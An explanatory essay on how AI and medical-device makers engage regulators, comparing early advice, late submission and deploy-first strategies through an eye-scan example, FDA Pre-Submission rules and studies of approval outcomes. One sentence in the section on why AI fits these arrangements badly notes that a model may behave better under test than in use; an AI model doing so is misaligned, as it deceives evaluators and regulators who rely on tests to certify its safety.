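# Developing AI systems with regulators or presenting them with a finished product

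## Three ways to bring an AI system to a regulator

Companies that build AI systems for supervised fields such as medicine, road transport and banking have to satisfy a regulator, the public body that enforces the field's rules. Some talk to the regulator while they are still designing the system. Others finish the product and then ask for permission to sell it. Still others start selling it and deal with the regulator afterwards. The timing affects how much it costs to correct a mistake and who bears the risk while evidence is missing.

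Early engagement means working with the regulator while the system's design, tests or intended uses can still change. In its closest form, co-development, the company and the regulator's staff work out parts of the test plan or the conditions of use together. Late submission means bringing a finished system to the regulator for approval before anyone uses it, with little or no earlier contact. A deploy-first approach means putting a system into use before seeking approval, or on the claim that it needs none. A regulator always approves a system for an intended use, meaning a stated purpose with stated users and conditions.

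### One eye-scan system, three dates

Suppose a company of twenty people wants to sell pharmacies software that examines photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to identify patients with signs of diabetic eye disease. The United States has a rule for this kind of product. Section 886.1100 in eCFR's *Title 21*, the government's online edition of its food, drug and device regulations, requires clinical tests under the expected conditions of use. The tests must measure how often the software misses disease, how often it raises a false alarm, and how much the results vary with the camera and the operator. The maker must also train users and test whether the training works.

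In month 3 the company has a prototype, a store of hospital photographs and a draft plan for a clinical study. Under early engagement it takes the plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices. The FDA can learn what the software is for and how the company means to test it, but nobody knows yet how well it will work, and almost everything can still change. A reviewer notices that the study will use trained photographers and a single camera model in one hospital, while the customers will be pharmacies whose own staff take the pictures. The company rewrites the plan to include pharmacy staff and two more cameras. The study costs more and starts a few weeks later, but the company doesn't have to discard any finished work.

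Under late submission, the FDA first hears of the system in month 18, when the company files the results of the study it originally planned. The agency receives error rates from 900 patients, a description of the algorithm and a draft label, far more than the company could have shown it in month 3. The study still has the same gap. To close it, the company must either run a second study, which might take a year, or narrow the intended use to hospital clinics with that one camera. Warnings and instructions are still easy to change, but the company has already spent its study budget, and the hospital market may be too small to repay it.

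In the deploy-first version, the company skips the study, describes its product as wellness information that needs no approval, and starts selling to pharmacies in month 12. The FDA learns of the product in month 24, when an eye specialist reports several patients whose disease the software missed. By then the software has read 40,000 people's scans, under the conditions that the hospital study left out. Nobody can count the misses, because people weren't examined again if the software found no disease. With that count, the scans could have been the best evidence of all. The FDA can stop sales and the company can correct the software for future customers, but neither can take back the results that people have already relied on.

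David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his argument that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that by the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. Part of the reason is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that groups with an interest in a technology's survival gather around it and obstruct control. In the example, these groups are the pharmacies, which have bought cameras and trained staff.

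The eye-scan case also qualifies the dilemma, because the regulator learned rather little from a year of use. Regulators learn more over time only if someone arranges to measure what happens. Regulatory sandboxes and staged permits try to get those measurements from limited use, while changes are still easy to make. In a sandbox, a regulator supervises a time-limited trial and sometimes relaxes rules for it. Staged permits widen permission step by step.

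### What the law requires and what the firm chooses

The strictest legal setting is approval before sale. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regulator requiring a firm to test its product, then using the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They argue that the power to require tests and the power to withhold approval reinforce each other. The regulator can dictate how a firm tests because the firm needs the results to win approval, and a firm that expects a demanding regulator tests more than it would for its own purposes. A regulator that can require tests or disclosure but cannot withhold approval lacks this leverage.

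The FDA's *PMA Approvals* describes the full version of premarket approval for medical devices. A new device with no equivalent on the market automatically falls into Class III, the most heavily regulated class, and its maker cannot sell it until the agency approves an application or moves the device to a lower class. Retinal software is in Class II, and its maker can usually take a lighter route, the 510(k) notification, by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The agency calls this clearance rather than approval, but both come before the sale. The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* points out that both also put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, instead of leaving the public or an enforcement agency to find the harm.

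Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the rules, and the regulator can challenge the declaration afterwards. American car safety works this way. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not issue approvals, according to *OVSC Mission*, its account of its compliance office. Each year it buys new vehicles from dealers, pays independent laboratories to test them, and investigates apparent failures, which can lead to a recall. Federal law also forbids anyone to issue a certificate if, with reasonable care, they would have had reason to know it was materially false or misleading (OpenJurist, *49 USC 30115*).

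The EU's AI Act combines outside assessment with self-certification. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, whose wording here predates a 2026 amendment, makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit assessment, check their own compliance without an outside assessor. AI inside an already regulated product follows that product's procedure. For eye-scan software, this normally means review by a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. As of 2026, the Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the start for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, a category that includes medical devices according to the National Law Review. The older medical-device rules already apply to European companies that make eye-scan software.

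The loosest approach is to enforce the law after harm occurs, which lawyers call ex post regulation. Nobody checks the product or demands a declaration before release, and the law acts through damages claims, fines and orders to stop. The AI Now Institute's *Ex post* gives liability for harm from an AI product as an example. The drawback is that enforcement often comes too late to repair the damage. Most regimes combine some ex post enforcement with requirements before release. The FDA can recall a device it has cleared, and *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes how national surveillance authorities can order a maker to correct or withdraw a system under the AI Act.

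All of this leaves open when a firm first contacts the regulator. The eye-scan company needs approval before sale, so it must make contact before launch, but it can do so in month 3 or month 18. Russ Altman, a Stanford professor who helps to lead an FDA-funded research centre, says in Stanford eCorner's *Innovation-Driven Engagement with Regulators* (2022) that start-ups usually wait too long, like doctoral students who put off meeting their committee until everything is finished. He also recalls heads of very large technology companies who, about ten years earlier, refused any project that might involve the FDA. Such refusals are easy to overlook because comparisons of firms that make contact early and late leave out products that were never built.

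Where makers certify their own products, a firm can still consult the regulator early, but it has no approval to apply for. Late submission therefore barely applies, and firms normally and lawfully sell without the regulator's permission. The same is true in fields where the law applies only after harm has occurred. Deploying first is illegal only where the law requires prior approval, and even there a firm may dispute whether the requirement covers its product.

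### Why AI fits these arrangements badly

An engineer can check the drawings of a bridge against the known properties of steel. An inspector has much less information to check for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training rather than written rules, so people learn what it does mainly by running it on test cases. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certification procedure based on such testing, in which the certifier samples the system's behaviour and needs no access to its internal parameters or design documents.

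The result then depends heavily on which cases are chosen. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong with a medicine and have long-established statistics for harms such as liver damage. Carpenter and Ezell find no equivalent for the most advanced AI models, and they warn that behavioural tests can mislead. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, and a model may behave better under test than in use. A held-out test set, which the developer never sees, guards against leaks but does little about a model that behaves differently when tested. The study plan is therefore the most valuable thing for the eye-scan company to discuss in month 3, since by month 18 nothing else would be as expensive to fix.

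Software also changes after release. The company may retrain its system on new photographs or adapt it to a new camera, and each change can shift the error rates, so the law needs a rule for when a changed system counts as a new product. For Class III devices, the FDA's *PMA Conditions of Approval* generally requires a further submission before any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The AI Act likewise requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes to a continually learning system that its maker specified at the start. The FDA similarly lets a maker carry out later changes without a new application if they are listed in a predetermined change control plan, which the agency approves along with the device.

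Changes to the system cause problems no matter when the firm approaches the regulator. Advice from month 3 may concern a design the company has abandoned by month 18. A clearance in month 18 may delay a known improvement, and investigators who arrive in month 24 may find that the version that missed the disease no longer exists. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes oversight after release as the weaker part of the American system for medical AI and predicts that the imbalance will grow as more devices reach the market.

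The eye-scan software has one purpose, and its label must warn users against screening for anything else. A general-purpose model that can read a retinal photograph can also summarise a contract, and its developer may have no contact with the clinic that uses it. The clinic's choices affect the risk, but it may lack the expertise and inside information to test the model properly, a problem Carpenter and Ezell note for such users in general. It is then unclear whether the developer or the clinic should approach a regulator, and which regulator that should be.

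### Telling a good scheme from good firms

Firms that engage early with a regulator may do better than firms that do not, even if the engagement did nothing for them. The difference could be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from which firms chose a scheme, or which firms the regulator chose for it, rather than from the scheme itself.

Suppose 200 companies are developing medical AI. Half are strong, with experienced staff and good data, and each has an 80 percent chance of winning approval within two years. The other half are weak, and each has a 30 percent chance. A regulator opens an advice scheme that has no effect on any company's chance of approval. Eighty strong companies apply but only 20 weak ones, because strong companies have staff to spare for the paperwork. The regulator has 50 places and fills them by lottery, which happens to select 40 strong companies and 10 weak ones.

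| Group | Strong firms | Weak firms | Expected approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted to the scheme | 40 | 10 | 35 | 70% |
| Applied but lost the draw | 40 | 10 | 35 | 70% |
| Never applied | 20 | 80 | 40 | 40% |

The regulator could truthfully announce that 70 percent of participants won approval, against 50 percent of all other companies (75 out of 150), but the whole gap comes from who applied. Comparing participants with the applicants who lost the draw correctly shows no effect.

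Few regulators choose participants by lot. If this one had picked fifty strong applicants on merit, 80 percent of the participants would have won approval, compared with 60 percent of the applicants it turned away, so even that comparison would have made a useless scheme look effective. Selection can also make a helpful scheme look worthless. Companies with unusual products have the most to ask a regulator, and those products may be harder to get approved.

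Approval rates have another weakness as a measure of whether early contact made a system safer, because the agency that runs the scheme often decides the approvals too. Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. It can happen without corruption, through long cooperation or through rules that established companies can afford to follow but start-ups cannot. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, a think-tank opinion piece, raises this concern about government approval of AI models. A captured agency might approve its regular partners more readily whatever the quality of their products, so recalls, crashes and missed diagnoses are better evidence than approvals.

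## What early contact costs and what it saves

Early contact pays for itself when it costs less than the late redesign it can be expected to prevent. That expected saving is the fall in the chance of failing review, multiplied by the cost of fixing the product afterwards:

*contact cost < (failure risk without contact − failure risk with contact) × cost of late redesign*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that early contact costs the eye-scan company $0.5 million for staff time, a regulatory adviser and a larger study. It lowers the company's chance of failing review from 40 percent to 15 percent. Failure would mean a second study and a year of lost sales, which together cost $5 million. The expected saving is 25 percent of $5 million, or $1.25 million, so the company comes out $0.75 million ahead. It would break even if failure cost $2 million, because 25 percent of that is $0.5 million. A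 company that could fix a failed application for less, perhaps by rewriting a label, would save money by filing first and waiting for the reviewers' response.

Late changes can cost far more than $5 million. In *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, Stern (2014) describes how Acorn Cardiovascular believed in 2002 that the FDA was close to approving its device for shrinking enlarged hearts. The agency instead recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million. Spending $0.5 million on early contact would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of such a cost by two percentage points, though the case doesn't show whether earlier talks would have changed what the FDA wanted.

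The fall in risk is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. The company might take its figures from past applicants, of whom 40 percent failed without early contact and 15 percent failed with it. But if half of that gap exists because better firms seek contact, the company's own risk would fall by only 12.5 percentage points. It would then save $625,000, little more than it spent, and the break-even redesign cost would double to $4 million. Strong firms also have less risk to remove. A firm with a 10 percent chance of failure can save at most $500,000.

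The result of deploying first also depends on the profit from sales before the regulator acts, the chance that it acts, and the loss if it does. This example assumes an early profit of $3 million and a loss of $10 million from refunds, fines, legal fees and a redesign ordered by the regulator. It also assumes that a company the regulator leaves alone goes on to earn as much as an approved one. The table compares each choice with filing late and passing the first time.

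| Choice | Calculation ($ million) | Expected result ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Early contact | −0.5 − (15% × 5) | −1.25 |
| Late submission | −(40% × 5) | −2.0 |
| Deploy first, 30% chance of enforcement | 3 − (30% × 10) | 0 |
| Deploy first, 60% chance of enforcement | 3 − (60% × 10) | −3.0 |

On these numbers, deploying first is more profitable than early contact until the chance of enforcement reaches 42.5 percent. If the company would go bankrupt after losing $6 million, its owners lose no more than that, so the threshold rises to about 71 percent, and customers and creditors absorb the other $4 million. Where the law requires approval before sale, deploying first is illegal, and the extra profit is an incentive to break the law. A regulator can weaken that incentive by catching more offenders or by catching them sooner, which reduces their early profit.

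### Costs and benefits that fall on other people

The company counts a missed diagnosis only if it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or a lost customer. At a 30 percent chance of enforcement, it gains $1.25 million by deploying first instead of consulting early. If fifty patients lose sight that timely treatment would have saved, the harm is $5 million even at $100,000 per patient, which is four times the company's gain. Delay also hurts patients if a good product could have helped them in the meantime. Grennan and Town (2015) estimated this trade-off for medical devices in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*. They could not distinguish American testing policy from the policy that would maximise total benefit in their model, and they found that the EU could gain from more testing.

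Disclosure is another drawback that is hard to measure. A company that makes contact in month 3 shows outsiders its design and study plan long before launch. Even if the regulator keeps the documents confidential, its staff will remember what they learned when they question the next applicant or write a guideline. And once the company has described a weakness to the regulator in writing, it will struggle to claim later that it didn't know.

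Rivals benefit for free, because the first company helps the regulator work out what evidence to demand and later companies can follow the same requirements. If three rivals each save $0.5 million this way, the first company has created $1.5 million of value that it cannot collect, and it might do better to let another company go first. Stern found a hint of how much competitors value this benefit in votes at 110 meetings of FDA expert committees. Members with financial conflicts of interest were 18 percent more likely to vote for a new device, but no more likely to vote for a new drug. The device pattern came from votes for competitors' products, which is consistent with these members trying to make approval easier for later entrants.

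### The pioneer's disadvantage

Stern's main study measured one disadvantage of going first, the extra time under review. It covers 847 high-risk devices whose makers applied to the FDA between 1977 and 2007. They fall into 249 product codes, the agency's narrow categories for devices with the same design and function. Stern compared the first device in each code, the pioneer, with the next one whose maker applied after the pioneer won approval. She adjusted for the firm, its past approvals, the medical specialty, the year and any priority review. Pioneers spent 7.2 months longer in the approval process, a difference of 34 percent. The journal version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), reports the same figures.

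Only the first device in a product code faced a statistically significant delay. Among 693 drugs from the same period, by contrast, each later place in the queue was associated with a review about 2 percent longer. Stern attributes the difference to how much applicants know beforehand. Drug trials normally follow three standard phases, and doctors give drugs in only a few ways. Device trials take many forms, and the FDA often hasn't decided how it will judge a new kind of device when the first application arrives.

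Another possible explanation is that reviewers need time to understand new technology. Stern could test this because the FDA sometimes assigns a new code to a variation on a familiar device, such as an implanted defibrillator with two electrodes in the heart instead of one. Among 183 heart devices, the first in a new code took five to seven months longer, even after she accounted for whether the FDA had already approved that general type. Being the first of its general type made no detectable difference. But the test included only eight types of device, and the margin of error on the effect of novelty is about eleven months in either direction, so the test could have missed a sizeable effect.

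Published guidelines made a clearer difference. The FDA received its first application for a drug-eluting stent, a coated metal tube that holds an artery open, in 2002. It published its criteria for judging these stents in 2008, after five makers had applied and four had won approval. Average approval time then fell from 15.4 months to 8.8. Times also fell after the agency published criteria for other stents, heart valves and catheter devices. Stern estimates that approval times fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months, across all nine product codes involved.

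Some of that improvement might have happened without the guidelines. The FDA wrote them after gaining experience with each device, and that experience alone could have sped up its reviews. The comparison also relies on 49 approvals before publication and only 15 after. The data include only approved devices, so the later group would omit any slow reviews still under way when Stern collected the data. This would make the guidelines look more effective than they were.

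Stern also did not compare firms that consulted early with firms that did not. In the approval process she describes, makers of high-risk devices confirm their development plan with the FDA before clinical trials begin, so the pioneers were slow to win approval despite early contact. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, she recommends that firms go further and help the FDA develop standards "very early in the new product development process". Her results make that plausible, but they also show why a firm might refuse, because it would do the work and its followers would get the faster reviews.

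A pioneer has the market to itself for 3.8 years on average, and the 7.2-month delay equals about 16 percent of that period. Stern also estimates that tying up capital for the extra months costs at least $6.7 million, or 7 percent of the $94 million it takes to bring a high-risk device to market. The length of the delay comes from FDA records, but the $94 million comes from a survey in a study that attacked the FDA's process as unpredictable and expensive. MedCity News reported that associations of device makers and investors sponsored the survey. Delay can also use up patent protection. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of the EU's rules, points out that patent terms run from filing and that device makers there have no legal way to recover the time lost to assessment.

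### Who can afford to go first

A large manufacturer can pay for seven months of waiting from the sales of its other products. A company of twenty people that spends $400,000 a month and has no sales would spend $2.9 million while it waited. The eye-scan company has some protection, because its product is in a lower risk class than the ones Stern studied and can take the lighter route if a similar product is already on the market. But some company has to bring the first product in a category to the regulator, and a small firm with a new idea is often badly placed to do it.

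Stern's evidence on heart devices fits this. The share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers, depending on how she defined "constrained". The gap doesn't prove that review times kept small firms out, since they may also lack the money for large trials or a sales force. Small pioneers that ran out of cash before approval would not appear in her data. *Regulating the Innovators*, by Rogers, provides more direct evidence. After the FDA lowered its requirements for a type of device, the paper found, entry by firms with no previous device submissions rose by 600 percent.

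Even a large firm with enough money may not go first. In interviews for *Stuck in translation*, a study of digital health, people who worked with drug and device companies described a "caution first" culture that grew out of strict approval processes. Unclear rules also delayed projects at these companies. Going first would be easier for large and small firms if regulators published their criteria before the first application.

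### Why a promise can be worth more than advice

Guidelines set out what a company should prepare, and make it awkward for the regulator to demand more later. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models the second effect mathematically. A company and a regulator start with the same estimate, *q*, of the chance that a product is good. The company pays for research, and both sides see each result as it arrives and revise *q* up or down. Approval brings the company a fixed gain whether the product is good or bad. The regulator gains *G* from approving a good product, loses *B* from approving a bad one, and neither gains nor loses from a rejection.

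If the regulator had to decide immediately, it would approve when *qG* exceeded (1 − *q*)*B*, or equivalently when *q* exceeded *B*/(*G* + *B*). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, it would need to be 80 percent sure. A company that can make only one take-it-or-leave-it request therefore does research until *q* reaches 80 percent, then applies. It gives up earlier if the results are bad enough.

If the regulator can send the company back for more evidence as often as it likes, it holds out for more certainty, say 95 percent, because it doesn't pay directly for the extra research. The company expects this and abandons research sooner after bad news, so it drops more good products. The regulator can do better by committing to a standard before research begins. It would then choose a lower one, perhaps 90 percent, because the company keeps working when the standard is within reach. Henry and Ottaviani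 prove that this commitment makes both sides better off.

That result applies to early engagement. Reviewers might tell the eye-scan company in month 3 that three camera models are enough, but if they can still ask for five in month 18, the company faces a regulator that can always demand more. Talking early gives the company information, but it gets the further gain in the model only if the regulator makes a binding commitment.

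Commitment is not always best for society. If research were free and nobody minded waiting, commitment would always lead to the right decision, while the single-request arrangement would approve too many bad products. The ranking largely reverses when research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, because a regulator that ignores the company's costs sets too high a bar. The model also treats approval as irreversible. *Regulation with experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) allows for learning after launch and for withdrawal if the results are bad, and concludes that authorisation should be lenient wherever regulators use it.

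### Why firms may prefer not to know

A different problem arises when the regulator can act only after launch. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides a fixed budget between building a product and investigating the harm the product might do. If the chance of success rises in proportion to spending on the product, a firm that spends a fifth of its budget on investigation cuts that chance from 100 percent to 80 percent. It gains a 20 percent chance of discovering the harm, which then becomes public.

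After launch, a regulator that knows how harmful a product is can ban it or fine the firm. A regulator that doesn't know can investigate at a cost or try to ban the product without proof. Figueroa and colleagues first work out which fines, investigation budgets and powers to ban would lead the regulator to the best decisions for society. Under those rules, the firm never investigates. When the expected harm is moderate, the regulator lets an unexamined product stay on sale, so the firm gains nothing by investigating and risks a fine if it finds harm. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans unexamined products, but the fine for a known harm is so high that the firm wouldn't profit from proving that its product should be allowed.

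To get firms to look for harm early, lawmakers would have to accept worse decisions later. They could let the regulator ban products without proof even when the expected harm is small, or cap fines when it is large. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether firms or the regulator can investigate more cheaply. Figueroa and colleagues would leave most of the investigating to firms in fields such as digital platforms, where regulators struggle to assess harm and firms lose little by diverting resources to the task. Firms in a race each investigate less than a monopolist would, although together they may still find out more.

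The model assumes that firms cannot easily modify a product once they know the harm it causes, so its conclusions apply best to products of that kind. They apply less well to the eye-scan company, which can retrain its software or add a camera to its study. In the worked example, the whole benefit of early contact was the chance to make such changes cheaply. The model is more useful for explaining why a company that plans to deploy first might avoid running the study at all.

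Regulators can also limit how widely firms use a technology while evidence accumulates. In *Regulating transformative technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model many sectors that can adopt a technology such as generative AI while society learns about its risks. The best adoption path is gradual and usually speeds up over time. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. Without regulation, firms that don't bear all of the damage adopt at the wrong pace. A single rule for every sector helps but generally doesn't fully correct the pace.

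Using a different model, Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds instead that liability after the fact outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. But liability deters a firm only up to the amount it can pay, and the eye-scan company would go bankrupt still owing $4 million.

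## Regulatory advice before a formal application

The simplest kind of early engagement is pre-submission advice, in which a regulator gives feedback on the tests or evidence a company plans to include in its application. The company keeps control of the design, and the regulator only answers questions. According to the 2023 edition of its guidance, the FDA began offering this advice for medical devices in 1995, at first only on applications to test a device in patients. It now offers advice before every main type of device application. Its device centre received 4,431 requests for advice in the year to September 2025, according to the FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026).

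### How a company asks and the FDA answers

A company can ask the FDA for advice before an application by filing a Pre-Submission, which the agency tracks in its Q-Submission programme. Pre-Submissions are voluntary and, for now, free. The rules are in the FDA's *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025). The company describes how its device works, the intended use, any earlier contact with the agency, and the type of application it plans to file. The FDA estimates that a request takes 137 hours to prepare on average, or more than three weeks of one person's time.

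The most important part of a request for advice is the list of questions. The FDA has found it hard to deal with more than three or four substantial topics at once, and considers requests most effective when they have no more than seven to ten questions. A statistical analysis plan counts as one topic, and a plan for later software changes as another. Vague questions get general answers, so an eye-scan company would learn more by asking whether photographs taken by pharmacy staff on three camera models would support sales to pharmacies than by asking whether its study looks acceptable.

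The FDA refuses some requests for advice. It will comment on a study plan but doesn't have the staff to write one, so the company must propose a design and give its reasons. It also won't check finished results before the application, though a company may ask how to interpret an ambiguous early result. The FDA will discuss whether an older product could serve as the comparison for a 510(k) notification, but a company that wants to know its device's risk class must use a separate procedure.

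A company can also ask for advice too soon. The FDA warns that questions about performance tests may be premature if the company hasn't settled the intended use or still expects to change the technology. In month 1, when the eye-scan company is still choosing between pharmacies and hospitals, the FDA would have little to comment on. The company could get a useful answer in month 3, when it has chosen pharmacies as its market and drafted a study.

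Once the FDA has the request, it works to this timetable:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The FDA receives the request |
| 15 | The FDA finishes checking that the request is complete, and confirms or proposes a meeting date |
| 30 | The two sides agree on a date; if they fail, a manager contacts the company by day 40 |
| 70 | Deadline for written answers, or five days before the meeting if that is sooner |
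| 70–75 | Usual time for the meeting |
| 15 days after the meeting | Deadline for the company's draft minutes |

The meeting is optional, normally lasts an hour and usually takes place by video. A company that is satisfied with the written answers can cancel it. The company shouldn't bring new data, because the reviewers won't have had time to study them. It may bring health insurers, so that it can design one trial that satisfies both the insurers and the FDA. Nobody may record the discussion. The company drafts the minutes, the FDA corrects them, and the final version and the written answers together form the official record.

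Companies that apply without asking for advice first can still get it if the FDA puts their application on hold. If a company asks within 60 days of the hold letter, the agency aims to answer within 21 days, because the reviewers still remember the file. That is faster than the 70 days for a question at the design stage, but the eye-scan company would have finished the wrong study by the time of the hold.

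### How far the answer binds

The company doesn't have to follow the advice. If it chooses another approach, it should explain why in its application. The FDA says it intends not to change its feedback as long as the application matches what the company described and no important new safety or effectiveness issue has emerged. It may revise its feedback if research reveals a new risk, or if the company significantly alters the technology, labelling or intended use. The FDA must then acknowledge the revision, record its reasons and get a manager's agreement.

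The FDA's commitment is weaker than the binding one that made both sides better off in Henry and Ottaviani's model. The FDA promises to stand by particular answers, but it makes that promise in a guidance document that does not legally bind it. It doesn't promise to approve a product whose maker followed all of its advice. Companies also can't take its silence on a topic as approval, since reviewers concentrate on the questions they are asked and may later demand evidence on a topic that nobody raised. If companies haven't started a study within a year of receiving advice on it, they should check that the advice still holds.

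The conditions are harder for AI companies to meet because their products change quickly. If the eye-scan company replaces its neural network in month 10, advice about technical tests of the old network may no longer apply. Advice to recruit pharmacy staff and include three cameras should stay relevant longer, because it depends on where the company will sell the product and who will use it.

American law provides a product development protocol for high-risk devices, which comes much closer to the commitment in the model than a Pre-Submission does. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025* describes the protocol, in which a company and the agency agree early on what will demonstrate safety and effectiveness. Once the FDA declares the protocol completed, the device counts as approved.

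### Delays, staffing and a planned fee

The FDA met its deadline for 96.9 percent of requests between October 2025 and June 2026, down from 98.8 percent in the 2023 fiscal year. Answers took 62 days on average. The office that handles eye devices averaged 65 days and met the deadline for 95.3 percent of requests, while the heart-device office's on-time rate fell from 97.8 percent in 2023 to 91.4 percent. A few companies waited far longer, and the slowest answer to a 2025 request took 307 days.

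Meetings may be a bigger problem. Li and Newberger (2025) reported in a July law-firm blog post, *To Meet or Not to Meet*, that staff cuts had led some FDA offices to delay scheduling them. At least one office would not set a date until the company had read the written answers and decided that it still wanted to talk. Li and Newberger expected this to push meetings to three months or more after the request, which could disrupt a small company's fundraising as well as its study.

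The FDA's own figures show only a modest change. In the nine months to June, it missed the day-30 scheduling target for 130 meetings, compared with 153 in the whole previous fiscal year. Slightly more than half of completed requests ended in a meeting, about the same share as before. But Li and Newberger noticed that the agency's database automatically enters a meeting on day 75 that neither side has arranged. If the FDA counts those entries as scheduled meetings, its figures understate the delay.

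It is unclear how many staff remain to do the work. The FDA reported that it made 79 of the 83 hires it had promised for the 2025 fiscal year, and blamed a government hiring pause for the shortfall. Those figures don't include departures, and the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had lost thousands of staff in 2025 and had not supplied a headcount for its device centre in response to a freedom of information request. Former leaders of the centre described heavy workloads and little support for those who remained.

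The FDA and the device industry have negotiated new terms for October 2027 to September 2032, which need legislation from Congress. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the terms would keep the 70-day target for up to 5,000 requests a year and add written answers to follow-up questions within 45 days. Companies would also pay a fee for a first Pre-Submission, credited against the fee for certain later applications. The law firm Knobbe Martens puts the new fee at $2,000. This is far less than the $0.5 million that early contact cost in the earlier example, so the fee would mainly discourage companies with no serious plan to apply.

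A follow-up through the faster route must concern one substantial topic, run to about ten pages and come within 180 days of the original answer, according to Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V* (2026), a consultancy's reading of the draft agreement. The follow-up can't cover a full clinical study plan. The draft would also let a company ask for a supervisor's review if new feedback contradicts earlier feedback, which would make the FDA's promise a little firmer.

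All these targets concern speed. The FDA believes that early advice can improve applications and shorten reviews, but an agency could answer every question within 70 days without improving any products. European drug regulators have tried to measure the effect of the advice.

### Whether advice helped European drug companies

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, offers companies "scientific advice" on their trials. *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency* (Hofer et al., 2015) examined 232 drug marketing applications submitted between 2008 and 2012. Companies had sought relevant advice for 143 of them. In 118 cases, the researchers could judge whether the company had followed the advice on three matters: the main measure of benefit, the comparison treatment, and the statistical method.

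The EMA had found only 39 of those 118 trial designs acceptable when it first saw them. The table shows the outcomes of the applications, except for one from a company that changed an acceptable design and still won approval.

| Design when the company asked | Design in the application | Applications | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Followed the advice | 38 | 32 (84%) |
| Deficient | Corrected | 50 | 43 (86%) |
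| Deficient | Not corrected | 29 | 12 (41%) |

Companies that corrected a deficient design did as well as those that had an acceptable one from the start, and twice as well as those that did not correct theirs. Reviews of applications that followed the advice took 367 days on average, including time on hold, compared with 428 for the others.

These figures compare companies that followed advice with companies that ignored it. Testing whether it helped to ask for advice requires comparing companies that asked with those that didn't. Of the 143 advised applications, 106 succeeded, or 74 percent. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 89 unadvised applications, of which 62 succeeded, or 70 percent. With numbers this small, a gap of about four percentage points could easily be chance. Timing also explains part of the gap, because both approval rates and the use of advice were higher in the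 later years. Comparing applications within each year shrinks it to under three points.

The unadvised companies did better than the success rates in the table would predict. If two thirds of them had also started with deficient designs, and none had corrected them, about 55 percent would have won approval. Perhaps they had simpler products, or found the right design in published guidelines. The companies that ignored advice may also have been unusually weak, which would make 41 percent a poor estimate of what happens without advice. Any of these explanations would mean that the advice itself deserves less credit. If companies with difficult products asked for advice more often, however, the comparison would understate its benefit.

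Applications that followed the advice drew an average of 5.2 major objections from reviewers, against 9.6 for the rest. More than half of that difference came from objections about manufacturing quality and laboratory or animal tests, which averaged 1.6 for applications that followed the advice and 4.3 for the rest. Advice on clinical trials, such as which comparison treatment to use, doesn't improve manufacturing. The companies that followed it were probably better organised in general, which is the selection effect described earlier. Trial advice should do most to reduce objections about whether the drug worked, but the difference there was smaller, at 2.7 against 3.9.

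Hofer and colleagues also compared the 90 products whose makers asked for advice before their pivotal trials, the main trials supporting an application, with the 28 whose makers asked during those trials. In the early group, 78 percent followed the advice and 78 percent won approval. In the late group, both figures were 64 percent. Late askers who followed the advice won approval in 16 of 18 cases, as often as early askers who followed it. So early contact may help mainly because the company can still change the trial, as was assumed in the eye-scan example, though 28 products are too few to be confident.

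The study was written by people who worked for or with the EMA and had an interest in showing that its advice was useful. The agency also judged the applications after giving the advice, so some approvals may reflect reviewers' preference for their own recommendations.

### Evidence from software

Evidence from drugs applies only partly to AI. Stern noted that drug trials are more standardised than device trials. A drug's molecule also stays the same between the advice and the application, whereas an AI system may change, and its regulator may not have settled what the test cases should include. The questions about study design carry over best, because the eye-scan company, like a drug developer, has to choose a measure of success, a comparison and a statistical method.

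A smaller German study, *Innovationsunterstützung im BfArM* (Löbker, Böhmer and Höfgen, 2021), dealt directly with software. Since 2020, makers of health apps have been able to apply to the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) for a place on the list of apps that health insurance pays for, and the study followed the first 53 makers to apply. Of the 27 that had not sought advice, 17 (63 percent) withdrew their applications, while 7 of the 26 that had (27 percent) withdrew or were turned down. (The abstract gives 35 percent, which doesn't match the study's own count.) Eight of the ten makers that had won a listing by April 2021 had taken advice.

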